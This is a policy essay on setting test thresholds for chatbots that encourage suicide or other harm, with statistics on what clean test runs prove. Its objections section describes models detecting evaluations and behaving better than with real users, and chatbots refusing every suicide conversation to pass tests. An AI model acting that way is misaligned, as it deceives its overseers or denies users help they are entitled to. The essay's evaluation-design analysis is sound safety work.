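OpenAI once had a threshold for persuasion. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. Each category had a scale from low to critical, and the company could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion in April 2025. According to its announcement, the company now handles persuasion through other means, including the Model Spec (its published rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but criticised the separate decision to stop requiring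 safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models given extra training for a particular purpose, such as playing a companion.

The decision can be defended because a model's ability to persuade is a poor guide to the harm it does, so rules about its behaviour address the danger more directly than a scale of ability. But such rules don't set the failure rate at which a model should be held back. If the Model Spec forbids encouraging self-harm and a new model does it in one conversation in 500, someone still has to decide whether to release it. In October 2025 OpenAI said that its standard tests before release cover replies about suicide and self-harm, but it did not announce a score that would stop a release.

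Harmful persuasion could also be severe enough to fall within the framework's scope. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. In the earlier example, a chatbot that urged 1,200 people a week to go ahead might cause one death a week or 120. The lower rate would mean 52 deaths a year, well short of the definition, while the higher rate would mean more than 6,000 and meet the definition within months. Nobody has measured which rate is closer to the truth, so there is little basis for assuming the lower one.

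Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 set no threshold for persuasion either. The company acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models but thought the ability was still too poorly understood to make commitments about it. Its models can still do well on tests of propensity, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in those run by Kowal and colleagues. Both companies signed the EU code, so they have committed to assessing harmful manipulation even if their own frameworks omit it.

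### Four thresholds built from the legal elements

The four thresholds below are based on the legal elements of encouragement. No regulator or company has adopted them in this form, though parts resemble tests already in use. The numbers are only illustrative.

The encouragement threshold, like the English offence, applies to words. A test conversation is a failure if the user has described a plan for serious harm and the chatbot's reply is capable of encouraging it, whether or not anyone acts on the reply. There is no comparison group, because urging people to die is no more acceptable if rival chatbots do the same. English law relies on intention to protect innocent speech, but a test cannot, so it relies on the requirement that the user has disclosed a plan. This requirement excludes the student who asks about Hume. A developer might allow a failure rate of up to 0.1% for praise and 0.01%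 for urging, and would have to hold back any model that exceeded either.

An evaluator could adapt the Attempt to Persuade Eval by simulating a user who already favours the harmful act and not instructing the tested model to persuade anyone.

The effect threshold corresponds to causation. It limits the number of extra cases of harm that a developer expects its chatbot to cause, compared with giving people in the same situation a good reply. The developer estimates this number by multiplying exposure, propensity and persuasive effect within each group of users. Nobody can test this comparison experimentally for suicide, so the developer has to estimate the persuasive effect from experiments on milder outcomes and add a wide margin. It also needs more than one such experiment, because results may not carry over between domains. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports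 that a model's success in one domain did not predict its success in another, and that the AI was least effective on health. A weak effect on people's choice of supplements therefore does not show that the effect on suicide would also be weak.

The estimated number of deaths depends heavily on the borrowed figure. Suppose a million users a year describe a suicide plan, the chatbot encourages 0.1% of them, and their risk of dying is otherwise 1 in 1,000. If encouragement multiplied the odds of death by 3.6, the largest effect Google found on opinions, there would be between two and three extra deaths among the 1,000 encouraged users. If it raised their risk by ten percentage points, there would be 100. A developer that uses this threshold should have to publish the effect it assumed, because it could pass almost any model by assuming a low one. If a model exceeded the threshold, the developer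 would have to make it encourage suicide less often or reduce users' exposure to it, for instance by limiting companion features for users in crisis.

The warning threshold reflects the law's concern with vulnerable listeners. The chatbot fails if it encourages a user after a clear reason to stop, such as the user's doubts, an abandoned attempt, signs of delusion or an age under 18. A reason is clear if a reasonable person with the same information would have noticed it. This threshold differs from the encouragement threshold because failures may cluster. A chatbot might encourage only one user in 10,000 but keep agreeing with that user whatever they reveal.

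Evaluators can test for clustering without waiting for a rare failure. They write the chatbot's earlier encouragement into the conversation history, have the simulated user reveal that he is frightened and wants to live, and see what the chatbot does next. They also run the same conversation without the disclosure. A well-designed chatbot should reverse course nearly every time. If it keeps encouraging him in 5% of these conversations, a few hundred runs will show it. The developer should then disable long conversations on the subject until it has fixed the fault.

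The correction threshold applies an adapted form of recklessness to the developer. The developer crosses it if a responsible manager has seen credible evidence of a failure under one of the other thresholds, and the same version is still running after a fixed deadline. The remedy has to pass a repeat of the test that exposed the fault. In the earlier example of a chatbot that urges 150 users a month to go ahead with suicide, a 30-day deadline would allow about 150 more such messages, and a three-day deadline about 15. After the deadline, the developer would have to withdraw the version and tell a regulator. A court deciding on recklessness would also ask whether the risk was justified. The threshold omits that question because it is hard to imagine a justification for leaving a known tendency to urge suicide in place.

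If the man plans suicide, the three versions come out like this:

| Threshold | A: factual answer | B: praise for the plan | C: urging despite doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | No failure, but counts on a separate score for assistance | Failure | Failure, with the stricter limit |
| Effect | Adds to expected harm if he could not easily find the fact elsewhere | Adds to expected harm by an unknown amount | Adds to expected harm by an unknown amount, probably more than B |
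| Warning | No failure, but the chatbot should have withheld the dangerous detail | Failure if he has already shown a clear reason to stop | Failure |
| Correction | Crossed if the developer knew of unsafe answers like this and left them | Crossed if the developer knew of such praise and left it | Crossed if the developer knew of such urging and left it |

The entries would be the same if he planned to attack a colleague. An evaluator can fill in the encouragement and warning rows from a single transcript, at least for that conversation, but needs experiments for the effect row and the company's records for the correction row.

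### What a clean test proves

No finite test can show that a chatbot never urges anyone to die. Suppose an evaluator runs version C 3,000 times and the chatbot never does it. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, it would get through one run safely with a probability of 0.999, and through 3,000 independent runs with a probability of

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

A higher rate would make a clean result even less likely. The test therefore rules out rates above 0.1% with 95% confidence, but a rate of 0.1% remains possible. At that rate, 10 million such conversations would include about 10,000 failures. If each of the 1.2 million ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning in a given week had one such conversation, the total would reach 10 million in about eight weeks.

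There is a simple approximation for any number of clean trials:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / number of trials

| Independent trials without a failure | Highest plausible rate | Failures in 10 million conversations at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. But a developer that wants to promise no more than 1,000 urgings in 10 million conversations needs about 30,000 trials without an urging. Tests of that size are practical. Google DeepMind says outside testers used about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy to test Gemini 3 Pro. It reported only that overtly harmful replies were rare. But long conversations cost much more to run than single prompts.

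The approximation also assumes that trials are independent, which is often untrue in real tests. If an evaluator writes 30 scenarios and runs each 100 times, runs of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the total number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how alike their outcomes are. With m = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the 3,000 runs provide only as much information as about 275 independent runs, and the highest plausible rate is about 1.1%. An evaluator therefore learns much more from new scenarios than from repeating old ones.

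The result also depends on how accurately the AI model checks the replies. If it misses one failure in five, finding no failures in 3,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of 0.125%.

Repeated attempts make a passing result much weaker evidence. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing, by luck, a 3,000-run test that allows no failures. If a developer tests up to 14 slightly different versions with this rate and releases the first to pass, it has about an even chance of finding one. Developers should report every attempt and decide before testing how many failures they will allow. A test that allows one failure needs about 4,750 runs to keep the chance of a lucky pass at 5% for a model with this rate.

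Even 300,000 clean trials say little about long conversations if every run begins with a new chat.

### Objections

A criminal court judges one act after it has happened, whereas an evaluator judges a system before it has what may be millions of conversations. Legal elements may not keep their meaning when evaluators use them this way. A jury that hears that a message was capable of encouraging suicide also decides whether the sender intended that effect. Recklessness describes a person's attitude to a risk, which a failure rate does not measure.

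The law already judges conduct before any harm occurs, through inchoate offences, and the consequences are much graver than those of failing a test. A developer that fails only has to retrain its model, so it can reasonably bear the burden of proof, much as a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe enough before selling it. This argument works well as long as the consequences stay mild. If legislators attached prison sentences to failing the test, the developer would deserve the protections of a criminal trial, including proof of someone's state of mind.

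Another objection is that human persuaders are the wrong baseline. A chatbot that urges suicide might look unremarkable compared with a skilled human, since Michelle Carter and Tyler Webb were effective too. But criminal law has never excused a speaker for being no more persuasive than others. A chatbot can also hold thousands of conversations at once, which a human can't, so it could do far more harm in total even if it is no more persuasive in each conversation.

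Human baselines are useful for assessing misuse. Someone who wants to manipulate voters can already hire canvassers, so comparing an AI system with them shows what the system would add. A human baseline is not the right comparison when a chatbot, unprompted, encourages a user to do something harmful, because nobody would otherwise have hired a person to do it. The chatbot's reply should instead be compared with one that takes the user's doubts seriously.

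A similar problem affects comparisons with other AI systems. In deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, Google DeepMind may consider whether other public models have the same ability and weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. This is logical for one company at one moment, but if every company reasons this way, each can point to the others and none has to improve. The law of complicity does not let members of a crowd that encouraged an attacker excuse themselves by pointing to the rest of the crowd.

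Strict limits may also lead chatbots to refuse to discuss suicide. The easiest way for a developer to pass the encouragement threshold is to have its chatbot end every conversation that mentions suicide, which is the response that critics of liability fear.

The remedy is to measure refusals in the same test. An evaluator with 3,000 transcripts can also count how often the chatbot broke off or gave only a helpline number, and a model should have to stay under one limit for harmful replies and another for refusals. Developers already collect such data. Google DeepMind reports unjustified refusals of borderline requests next to its safety results, although only as a change from the previous model. The two limits will probably conflict mainly over version A, because a chatbot can avoid versions B and C and still keep talking.

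The hardest objection to answer is that developers can game the tests. A developer that knows the scenarios can train its model on them until it passes, without making it any safer elsewhere. Google has published everything needed to repeat its studies with human participants, as King explains, which helps other researchers check the results but also lets developers see what the test contains. The model itself may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would with a real user. Google DeepMind included a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of weapons risks for Gemini 4 Argon, but no matching section for manipulation.

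Developers would find it much harder to train a model to the test if outsiders wrote and ran secret scenarios and replaced them regularly. This would help less with a model that recognises tests in general, so evaluators also need to compare test results with a sample of real conversations, under strict privacy rules. If the chatbot encourages 0.01% of simulated users who describe a plan but 0.2% of real users who do, the test has failed to predict how the chatbot responds to real users, whatever the reason for the gap.

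The correction threshold is useful here because it can start from a complaint. The developer does not know beforehand which conversation a family will send in, and the chatbot was talking to a real user. The developer can still game the deadline, for example by routing complaints to staff who do not count as responsible managers. An evaluator should therefore measure the deadline from when the company receives the complaint, rather than from when a manager reads it.
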